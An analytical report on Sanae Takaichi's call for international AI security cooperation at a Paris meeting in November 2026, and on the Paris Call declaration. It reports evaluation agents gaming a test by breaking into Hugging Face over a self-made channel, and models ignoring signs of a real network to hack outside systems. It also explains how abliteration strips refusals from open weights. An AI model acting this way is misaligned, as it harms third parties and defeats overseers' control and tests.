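# Sanae Takaichi's call for international cooperation on AI security at the French-hosted meeting of 9 November 2026

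## Advanced AI and the two risks Takaichi named

On 9 November 2026, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined by video a meeting on AI and security hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. She named two dangers of the most advanced AI, its use in cyberattacks and loss of control over it, and called international cooperation essential because the effects cross borders (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). However, Japan did not sign the meeting's declaration, a contrast that Ziegler (2026) put in the headline of *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. Takaichi's appeal is hard to judge without knowing how real the two dangers were by then.

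Takaichi, of the Liberal Democratic Party, has been prime minister since 21 October 2025 and is the first woman to hold the office. A month after taking office, she spoke with Macron for about ten minutes at the G20 summit in Johannesburg and asked for close coordination during France's 2026 presidency of the G7 group of large advanced economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Prime Minister TAKAICHI Held a Talk with President of the French Republic* (2025).

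The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model that counts as frontier in spring may no longer count by winter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that were trained for a wide range of tasks but perform extraordinarily well on cyber tasks. A government therefore cannot deal with hacking ability by regulating a separate class of hacking software, because the product that can hack is the same one that drafts letters and writes code.

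A model by itself only produces output such as text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and given a goal. It takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, sometimes for hours, with no person approving each one. In security work, an agent looks for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that let an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as reading private files or running commands. An exploit is a method of using such a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's maker does not yet know about and so has no fix for.

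Developers test their own models for these abilities, but they also have products to sell. Independent evaluation means testing of a model's capabilities and risks by someone other than its developer. Much of the public evidence on AI and hacking comes from one such tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that dates from 2023. By late 2025 the British AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. (Japan has an AI Safety Institute with the same initials.)

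### AI in cyberattacks

To attack a company's network, an intruder surveys it, gains access to one machine, collects passwords or extra permissions there, and moves from machine to machine until they control the whole network. Professionals know how to do each step, but joining the steps together is the laborious part, and this has long limited how many attacks a group could run.

The British institute tests a model's individual skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". It separately tests whether the model can carry out a whole attack, from first access to takeover, on a cyber range, which is a simulated network of many machines.

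Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in its Mythos line, on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published the same month, put the model's success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks at 73 per cent; no model could complete any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so the results probably understate what an attacker with more time and money could achieve with it.

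In the same evaluation, Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial controls. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which completed both ranges.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and the test results support doing so. As AISI noted, cyber skill of this kind is dual use. A model that can find flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers. Limiting access gives defenders a head start, but this argument holds only until other developers reach the same level.

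They reached it within the year. The institute built tougher ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, and on 1 December 2026 it reported on the toughest so far, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, whose network was small and weakly defended, and its builders chose not to plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

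The comparison between models is the most informative part of the result, because the Astra models always succeeded on the same range where GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The April and December tests used different networks, so their success rates can't be compared to measure the rate of progress. Zero Energy also had no planted route, so a sceptic can't say that the models solved a puzzle whose author had made sure it had an answer. The models had to find weaknesses that the builders did not know they had left, and the institute found that both did original security research in the process.

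The attacks were also cheap. The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The quickest of the model's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At these prices, a small criminal group could afford to attack many networks at once.

The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a public version refuse to help with an attack. No security team was watching the simulated network or trying to remove the intruder. An error in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. The result therefore measures what a model can do once someone has got around the safeguards, and does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. That measure matters to a government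 that has to plan for stolen models, tricks that defeat the filters, and later models released without safeguards.

OpenAI had already drawn a similar conclusion about its own models. Under the company's internal safety rules, one way a model can qualify as "Critical" in cybersecurity is by finding and building, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected real systems. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors one level lower, at "High". The British institute said the Zero Energy result supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* concluded that progress at this pace changes the risk calculation for every organisation, and the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience at once, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’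 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

In the autumn of 2026, attackers were using AI in less exotic ways. The British agency had warned for months of a wave of attacks that had not arrived. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had said that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but that by late September attacks had still not risen comparably. As late as 3 November, officials were saying that the surge in newly found vulnerabilities had not led to a matching surge in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

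Three weeks later the assessment had changed. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers had taken software that security firms use for authorised test intrusions, combined it with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and let it run. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found no novel weaknesses among those exploited and no capability in the tools that an ordinary attacker would have lacked before. In Japan, Takaichi had told a ministerial meeting on cybersecurity on 26 October that a series of cyberattacks on Japanese companies had caused large data leaks, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's record of the meeting, *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026).

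The laboratory result is consistent with the field reports. Zero Energy shows the most that the best models can do without safeguards, while the NCSC's finding concerns what ordinary criminals do with less capable models against organisations that have neglected routine precautions. The old advice still works for those organisations, but the agency said they now have less time to follow it. Defenders also have AI, but they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can, according to Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, whose argument Martin reported in September.

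### Loss of control

The other risk Takaichi named, loss of control, can arise without a criminal. It occurs when an AI system acts outside what its developers or operators allow and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The events of summer 2026 met the first of these conditions but did not clearly meet the second.

Over those months, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. As Martin noted, they mostly used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Two sets of cases are the best documented.

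In July, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the independent AI evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored; stealing the answers was a lesser aim. They attacked Hugging Face because its computers held information that looked useful for doing well on the test, not as part of a wider plan against the company or its users.

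Anthropic was testing Claude models on hacking tasks and had told them they were in a simulation, but a human configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In four incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, the models broke into real outside systems. In one of these, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developer wants of the model. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

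The objection that these models did what their testers had asked, only in the wrong place, has some force for Anthropic's incidents, because the company had given its models a false picture of where they were. But the models also saw signs that the network was real and disregarded them, where a careful human tester would have stopped to ask. The objection is much weaker in the Hugging Face case, because there the agents set up their own communication channel and went after a target outside the exercise. METR was examining another organisation's models, while Anthropic was judging its own, so Anthropic's finding about concealment deserves outside review.

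None of this amounted to a lasting loss of control. Containment failed temporarily when the agents got out of the space their developers had marked off, but the developers still controlled the models and the computers that ran them. Investigators could later reconstruct what the agents had done and much of why. The agents' modest aims are only partly reassuring, because an agent can harm a third party without seeking freedom or power. These agents were pursuing a good score, and they intruded on outside organisations before anyone could correct the failure.

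The incidents also connect the two dangers Takaichi named. In each, weak control led to a cyber intrusion. An agent that can break into a hardened network on an attacker's orders can also do so when it misunderstands its own instructions.

### Why neither risk stays within one country

Few countries build frontier models. The United States and China lead their development (fnnews, 2026). Most other governments, including Japan's, therefore face risks from models that companies outside their jurisdiction train and test. For example, a regulator in Tokyo has no power to inspect a safety test that goes wrong in California.

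However, people use the models almost everywhere. Commercial models are accessed over the internet, so the attacker, the computer running the model and the victim may be in three different countries, and resold access may hide the attacker from the model's operator. According to Martin, Artex, the attack software most prominent in the NCSC's November warning, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the declaration from the November meeting, is based on the same observation that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact".

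Developers of some capable models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies or stop people from removing their safeguards. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones. In 2025 AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber ability. It later found a narrower one, but warned that this did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps in ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI published its own estimate in October 2026 as *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If that gap holds, a model with roughly the skill needed to solve Zero Energy will be available for download around the middle of 2027, in every country at the same time.

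## The meeting of 9 November 2026 and Takaichi's speech

The French presidency (the Élysée) published the fullest list of participants that evening in its *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). Macron's guests included the leaders of eight countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States. The United Nations and the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also sent representatives.

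The heads of seven AI companies also took part: the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Tokyo-based Sakana AI, and Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. The presidency singled out Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also names Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose organisation LawZero works on AI safety. Civil society groups also attended.

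The presidency's list of attendees includes neither China nor any Chinese developer. Google and Meta are also missing, so of the four developers whose models had reached real systems that summer, only OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting about preventing such failures. The presidency described the event as a continuation of the G7 leaders' talks with AI companies at Evian on 17 June, but the leaders of Germany and Italy, both G7 members, are not on the list. The list does not show whether Macron invited the others and they declined.

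Takaichi joined online, according to Jiji Press in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. The meeting was held both in person and by video, with about 50 participants in total. Macron's post on X, which Stanciuc reproduced, gives that number for the people he brought together "à Paris et en visio" (in Paris and by video). Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* gives the same combined count. The presidency's photograph shows a meeting room at the Élysée Palace, with leaders and company heads on a screen. Stanciuc, however, wrote that around 50 people joined by video, which would make the event almost entirely virtual.

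The time of the meeting is less certain. The Élysée posted the Paris Call at 20:35 Paris time (04:35 on Tuesday in Tokyo) and the communiqué 25 minutes later. The Call refers to "today's discussions" and their results, so the talks had presumably ended before it was posted. If the leaders met in the afternoon or early evening in Paris, Takaichi spoke late in the evening or in the middle of the night, Tokyo time.

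Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported on 6 November that Macron had invited European AI practitioners and researchers to Paris under the label "Global Tech Thinkers". By Monday evening, the presidency was listing heads of state and government first among the participants. Either the guest list grew late or the early report covered only the experts. The timing also gave the meeting a larger audience, because the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, opened the same Monday with AI among its main topics, according to Stanciuc.

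Macron and Takaichi were both dealing with recent cyberattacks at home. CNN reported on the day of the meeting that France had accused Iran of sabotaging supermarket refrigeration in October. The attackers made cooling units defrost at about 700 shops, spoiling food and setting equipment on fire, according to Open Magazine. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called it the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil. The magazine's report does not connect the attack with AI. In Tokyo, Takaichi had met ministers on 6 November to discuss an emergency package against cyberattacks. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, she told them that the government had to respond fast enough for attacks in the age of AI.

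### What Takaichi said

There is little public record of the speech. Jiji Press covered it in five short paragraphs, all in paraphrase, and took its photograph of Takaichi at the meeting from her X account. Its report gives the substance of her points but not her wording in Japanese, so it can't support an argument that depends on a single phrase. Two days after the meeting, Ziegler also reported her call for closer cooperation.

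According to Jiji, Takaichi began by saying that cutting-edge AI was creating new security challenges, "such as its use in cyberattacks and loss of control".

Takaichi had already raised the risk of cyberattacks on 10 July, when she told the government's AI strategy headquarters that high-performance AI could help solve Japan's problems and strengthen the country, but also created new risks such as misuse in cyberattacks. She did not mention loss of control in those remarks, which the Prime Minister's Office of Japan published in full, or in her statement to ministers on 6 November. In her speech to Macron's meeting, she treated loss of control as a security problem on the same level as cyberattacks. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had become public in the meantime. Jiji does not report that she mentioned them, so a link between those events and her new emphasis is plausible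 but unproven.

The addition strengthened Takaichi's case for international cooperation because the two dangers call for different kinds of help from abroad. A government can do a good deal about cyberattacks on its own, for example by making companies report intrusions quickly and repair known flaws. But when a test goes wrong abroad, officials in Tokyo depend on someone telling them.

English speakers also often place the two dangers in separate fields. "AI security" usually covers attacks by people, and "AI safety" covers harm from the system's own behaviour. The French word *sécurité* can cover both. Macron's meeting was titled "IA et sécurité", and the French name of its declaration uses *sécurité* alone where the English version has "safety and security". Takaichi's pairing of the two dangers suited that broad agenda.

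Her second point was that international cooperation is essential because the effects cross national borders. The Paris Call, published on the Élysée's website, adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The premise is sound, but it leaves most of the policy undecided. Governments that agree on it could share warnings, test models together, negotiate a treaty or simply keep talking, and these options would place very different burdens on governments and developers.

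Takaichi responded, as far as Jiji reports, by calling for deeper international discussion on how to encourage innovation and deal with risks at the same time. She had taken the same position at the Evian summit in June, where she called AI an engine of global growth and stressed the need to address its risks and build a "trustworthy" framework, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). Pairing the two makes practical sense because work on safety can speed up adoption by companies and public agencies, which will be slower to use a technology they do not trust.

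Cases where the two aims conflict are harder. Suppose a developer has a model ready for release and outside testers want two more months with it. Waiting delays whatever good the model would do and costs the developer money, while releasing it exposes other countries to unmeasured risks. A commitment to both innovation and safety doesn't settle whether the developer should wait, and Jiji reports nothing from the speech that would.

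She then explained that Japan aims to host an AI summit at an early date. Macron had already welcomed and supported the idea when the two met on 1 April, according to a summary by the Japanese foreign ministry, 外務省 (2026), and in July Takaichi told the minister in charge to start arranging it with other countries at once. The Paris meeting gave her a useful audience, since several of the leaders and company heads whom Japan would want at its own summit were listening. Jiji gives no date or venue for the summit.

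Her last reported point was that Japan hoped to help international cooperation progress under an "evolved" free and open Indo-Pacific, the current version of Tokyo's long-standing policy for a regional order based on law and open trade. This fits a little awkwardly with the argument about borders, because AI can affect every country, whereas the Indo-Pacific policy works through partners that broadly share Japan's outlook. Many observers see the policy as partly a response to China. Cooperation among partners may well be quicker to arrange, but it would leave out China, which builds some of the most capable models.

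In the reported speech, Takaichi did not call for binding rules, a new international body or any limit on the development of more capable models. Jiji's five-paragraph report inevitably omits things, but the agency is unlikely to have left out a Japanese prime minister's call for an AI treaty, which would have been the main news of the speech. In a picture caption, Ziegler credits her with supporting better regulation of AI systems. That goes further than Jiji, which mentions cooperation and discussion but not regulation.

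*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security, and that their chair's statement named a new high-level group of experts as one option. Japan belongs to the G7, so Takaichi could have backed the proposal in front of Macron, who held the G7 presidency, but nothing in Jiji's account suggests that she did.

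### Macron and the other participants

Macron was more specific, writing on X that everyone present had made commitments on three priorities. The first was better evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models, done independently and in public. The second was better sharing of alerts after a serious incident. For the third he used the French verb *responsabiliser*, which Open Magazine renders as holding developers accountable. The verb is softer than that translation because it can also mean encouraging developers to act responsibly, which a company would find much easier to accept.

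The second priority addresses a weakness that the summer's incidents exposed. Faster alerts would help a third party such as Hugging Face, which needs to know quickly when someone else's agents are inside its systems. It is also easier to check whether a government or developer has evaluated models and sent alerts than whether it has kept a promise to deepen discussion.

Macron's summary of the day differs somewhat from the declaration's. The Paris Call also records three areas of agreement, including evaluation and incident reporting, but it calls as well for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which Macron's post does not mention. Predictability largely benefits companies, which can plan around rules they know in advance, while the accountability Macron describes places a demand on them. Both ideas could fit into one law, but the post alone makes the consensus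 look sterner than the declaration does.

Macron's phrase "engagements de tous" (commitments from everyone) also needs some caution, because Japan, the United Kingdom, Sierra Leone and the United States took part but did not sign the declaration. They may have agreed to the three priorities in conversation, and Macron may have been referring to that. It is much harder to hold a government to an oral assurance given at a closed meeting than to a published signature.

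Takaichi had no obvious disagreement with the substance of Macron's proposals. In April, the two had agreed that deeper cooperation was needed on the safety and security risks of AI models, according to Japan's Foreign Ministry. In July, she had said that the Japanese government should be able to evaluate high-performance AI and would strengthen Japan's AISI for that purpose. On 9 November, Macron went further in public than she did. He named practices he wanted developers and governments to adopt, while Takaichi, in Jiji's account, named the problem and offered a place to continue the discussion.

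After the meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Britain chairs the G20 that year, so it too was proposing a forum that it would host. The G20 has an advantage over the group that Macron assembled, because both the United States and China are members. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can weaken or block a text.

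Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, but the American position is harder to read. Bessent's presence shows that Washington was willing to discuss the subject with foreign leaders and the heads of its own AI companies, but it sent its finance minister and did not sign. Stanciuc reports no American explanation for either decision.

All seven companies whose leaders took part signed the declaration, including the Tokyo developer Sakana AI. Several governments, including Japan's, did not sign it.

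## What the Paris Call commits its signatories to, and who signed

The Paris Call is a political declaration without legal force, so a signatory that breaks it cannot be taken to court or fined. Its effect depends largely on its wording. The signatories "commit" to some actions, but elsewhere they only "recognize" or "acknowledge" that something matters, which leaves them free to do very little about it. The full English text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

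The Paris Call's three commitments follow a preamble listing earlier work that the signatories want to build on. The list begins with the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort that Japan started in 2023, which produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers. It also includes the company commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, the G7 talks at Evian, a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September and an appeal titled "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

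### A common framework for evaluation

Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would concentrate on dangerous misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would also cover the risks of models that act more autonomously or depart from what their developers want, "including loss of control". The signatories' commitments therefore cover both of the dangers Takaichi named.

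A shared framework would make test results easier to compare. Evaluators now choose their own tests, and even one institute's results can be hard to compare over time. The British AISI, for example, used different networks in April and December. If institutes in Ottawa and Paris ran the same tests and scored them in the same way, each could rely on the other's results, and a government with no testing laboratory could roughly understand them.

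The signatories set no date for finishing the framework and assign nobody to draft it. They want it to build on "existing frameworks", which could include companies' own rules, such as those under which OpenAI rates its models "High" or "Critical" in cybersecurity. Developers know their models best, so their rules are a sensible place to start, but the rules differ between companies and someone would have to choose among them.

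The firmest promise in this part is that signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository. The text does not define "non-sensitive", so in practice whoever holds a finding decides whether to release it. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help an attacker repeat it. The British institute's Zero Energy report shows how much an evaluator can still publish, including success rates, costs and an error in its own setup. However, a developer could stretch the same exception to cover an embarrassing result. The repository's contents are also undecided. It "could" hold test results, risk assessments and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

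On technical work, the signatories only "recognize the role" that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can play. Government testing bodies use the network to compare their methods. The reference is still useful, because Japan, Britain and the United States all belong to the network and could help develop shared tests there whether or not they signed in Paris.

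### What developers must do

In the second commitment, signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with official oversight and independent third-party evaluation. The standards are those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so developers have none to comply with where an authority has done neither.

This matters most for the American companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the US government, whose authorities would be the obvious overseers, did not. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that these companies offer in Europe, but only the European Commission, which did not sign, can enforce those rules on developers. France, Finland and the Netherlands cannot. The Commission would also find it hard to supervise in-house tests in the United States, like those that went wrong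 in the summer.

Developers also have their own list of commitments, which includes disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The Call doesn't qualify this commitment with "where appropriate", but it also doesn't specify a recipient or a deadline, so a summary on a company's website might well be enough.

The wording on outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders a few days with a model, or no access at all, could argue that this is its existing practice. The earlier, general promise of third-party evaluation has no such conditions, but a developer that wanted to keep testers out would naturally rely on the later, more specific sentence. Macron had put independent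 and public evaluation first among the day's three priorities, but the companies conceded less on this than his summary suggests.

Developers also commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages is valuable because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when a mechanism that worked only on released products would have been useless. However, the text sets no threshold at which developers must shut a model down and gives no outsider the power to order them to.

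A switch also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and the language on monitoring is weaker. Developers "recognize the importance" of internal rules that require continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of new capabilities, red-teaming and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight. This commits them to an effort, and it would be hard for anyone outside the company to show that the effort had failed.

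The Paris Call devotes one sentence to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In it, developers acknowledge that people may remove or bypass a model's safeguards and that this needs to be dealt with, but they also want to keep the advantages that open weights bring to researchers, to new products and to safety work.

The sentence names one technique, abliteration. A user runs harmful and harmless requests through a model and compares its internal activity in the two cases to find the pattern associated with refusing. The user then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. The altered copy answers requests that the original would have refused and keeps most of its other abilities. The procedure takes far less computing than training a model.

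Developers do not promise to test a model with its safeguards removed, to delay publishing its weights or to withhold them. Their shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. An open-weight developer therefore has the same disclosure and evaluation duties as any other before release, but can do little to halt the model afterwards.

Several signatories benefit from this arrangement. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models, and Hugging Face's business is distributing models. The arrangement arguably also serves the public, since outside researchers can study a downloaded model in ways they cannot study one on a company's servers. A stricter clause would still not have bound the Chinese developers, since none of them signed.

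On liability, governments only recognise a need for the law to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The aim is partly to protect the people affected and partly to give companies legal certainty. The governments do not promise to pass such a law, and they do not settle which country's courts would hear a case.

### Alerts and whistleblowers

The third commitment is to information sharing, reporting and early warning. Signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but none promises to set one up by any date. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and AI control incidents. They also see value in exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover.

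The signatories want to share "precursor signals" of serious harm as well as news of completed incidents. In the attack on Hugging Face, the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents used could have counted as such a signal. The signatories mention sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. OpenAI could therefore have warned Hugging Face directly, since both are AI companies, but a hospital or bank whose systems an agent had entered would have to wait for its government to pass the warning on.

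The text also sets no time limit and does not define a "serious" incident. By comparison, the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive gives the organisations it covers 24 hours to send a first warning of a significant incident. Since the signatories want to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements, they could have borrowed a similar deadline.

The governments are much firmer on whistleblowers. They commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds, and the word "systemic" could exclude a complaint about one careless test.

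Employees had asked for such protection before. In 2024, current and former staff of companies including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic warned that developers could not be relied on to share information about capabilities and risks voluntarily, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. If they are right, outsiders will sometimes learn of a danger only because an employee reports it. But the governments promising protection do not include the United States. France can open a confidential channel to an engineer in San Francisco, but it has little power to stop an American employer from dismissing that engineer.

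### Who signed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Stanciuc names the same countries and companies. The list Government.nl published the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI and all the civil society organisations.

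| Government or company | On the French list of participants | Canadian list of signatories | Dutch list of signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
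| Sakana AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Domyn, Synthesia | No | Yes | Yes |

Dutch officials more likely worked from a list drawn up before the signing was complete than from an updated one, because their nine countries are exactly France and the eight guests whose leaders took part. The list could still be an update, since the Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. That would mean three governments signed overnight, while Sakana AI and four organisations either withdrew or were left off by mistake.

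Later reports also support the shorter list. Stanciuc's article, which names six countries, appeared more than nine hours after the Dutch page, and Ziegler reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed. Jiji's account of the meeting does not mention a signature, although a Japanese prime minister's signature would have been news. Japan probably did not sign, but the Dutch government, itself a signatory, has published that it did. Only a statement from the Japanese government or a correction from the Dutch government would settle the question.

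According to the Canadian list, five of the eight guest governments signed, as did the seven companies that had taken part and three others: Canada's Cohere, Italy's Domyn and Britain's Synthesia. Japan's Sakana AI, Synthesia and some of the leading American developers signed even though the Japanese, British and American governments did not. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are on neither list.

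### Why Japan may have stayed out

The Japanese government does not appear to have explained its decision, and *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* does not mention the declaration, so any explanation is inference.

Timing may explain why Japan had not signed. It was night in Tokyo during the meeting, and the several ministries that would normally need to agree to such a declaration may not have finished their work. The Dutch list fits this explanation, since it suggests that somebody expected Japan to sign. Japan also lost little by waiting while the declaration was open to new endorsements, though the explanation becomes weaker the longer Japan waits.

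Japan may instead have objected to particular clauses. Its AI law relies mainly on voluntary cooperation by companies, whereas the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards under official oversight. In July, Takaichi announced a review of that law and related rules, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Signing in November might have seemed to prejudge that review. But each country can choose the standards it recognises, and Japan could have accepted many of the looser promises without changing any law, though the whistleblower channels would have needed more thought.

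Another possible reason is deference to the United States, Japan's main ally, which did not sign either. Japan's record gives some reason to doubt this. Japan and 57 other states signed the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the list published by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) includes neither the United States nor Britain. However, Shigeru Ishiba was prime minister then, so this doesn't show that Takaichi's government would sign without the United States.

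Takaichi also wants to host an AI summit soon, and at Evian she told the other G7 leaders that Japan had led international discussions on AI, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Her government might therefore prefer to sign a text it had shaped itself. But signing the Paris Call would have brought further recognition to Japan's own Hiroshima process, which the text cites first.

Timing and the clause on oversight seem more convincing explanations. Takaichi had named the same two risks as the declaration and drawn the same conclusion about borders, so disagreement over the declaration's aims is unlikely. Britain's absence is more puzzling, because its AISI already does the kind of testing the signatories want to spread, and a common framework would probably borrow heavily from its methods.

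### Criticism and the claim of a first

The French AI safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc, who also noted the absence of shared risk limits. A risk limit is a threshold agreed in advance, such as a model's ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. A developer whose model crossed it would have to add protections or hold the model back. Without shared limits, each company decides for itself what is too dangerous while competing with the others.

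The wording supports CeSIA's complaint in other respects. The text has no timetable, no penalties and no body to report on progress. Its published versions also differ on verification, meaning checks on whether signatories keep their promises. The preamble in the Élysée's version calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version omits verification. None of the three commitments provides for it in either version.

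A few promises are still concrete enough for outsiders to check. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists, whether the six governments have opened channels for whistleblowers, and whether developers have published the known risks of their models. It will be much harder to show that a company failed to support outside testing "where appropriate".

The case for the Call is that a binding treaty would take years, while the models are changing within months. A voluntary text is available at once, and it gives officials, journalists and employees a published promise to hold companies to. Earlier pledges have had some effect of this kind. At the time of the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI cited its Seoul commitments as a reason for updating its internal rules for rating its models' risks. The companies might also not have signed the Call without the conditions in the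 text. Four civil society organisations signed too: Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. Presumably they thought a weak text was better than none.

This defence is weaker for the developers that did not sign. An alert system becomes more useful with each company that joins, and a Google or Meta model can break into another organisation's network as easily as an OpenAI one. Because several leading developers have not signed, the signatories also have a commercial reason to do no more than their rivals, for example when an outside evaluator asks for more time before a release.

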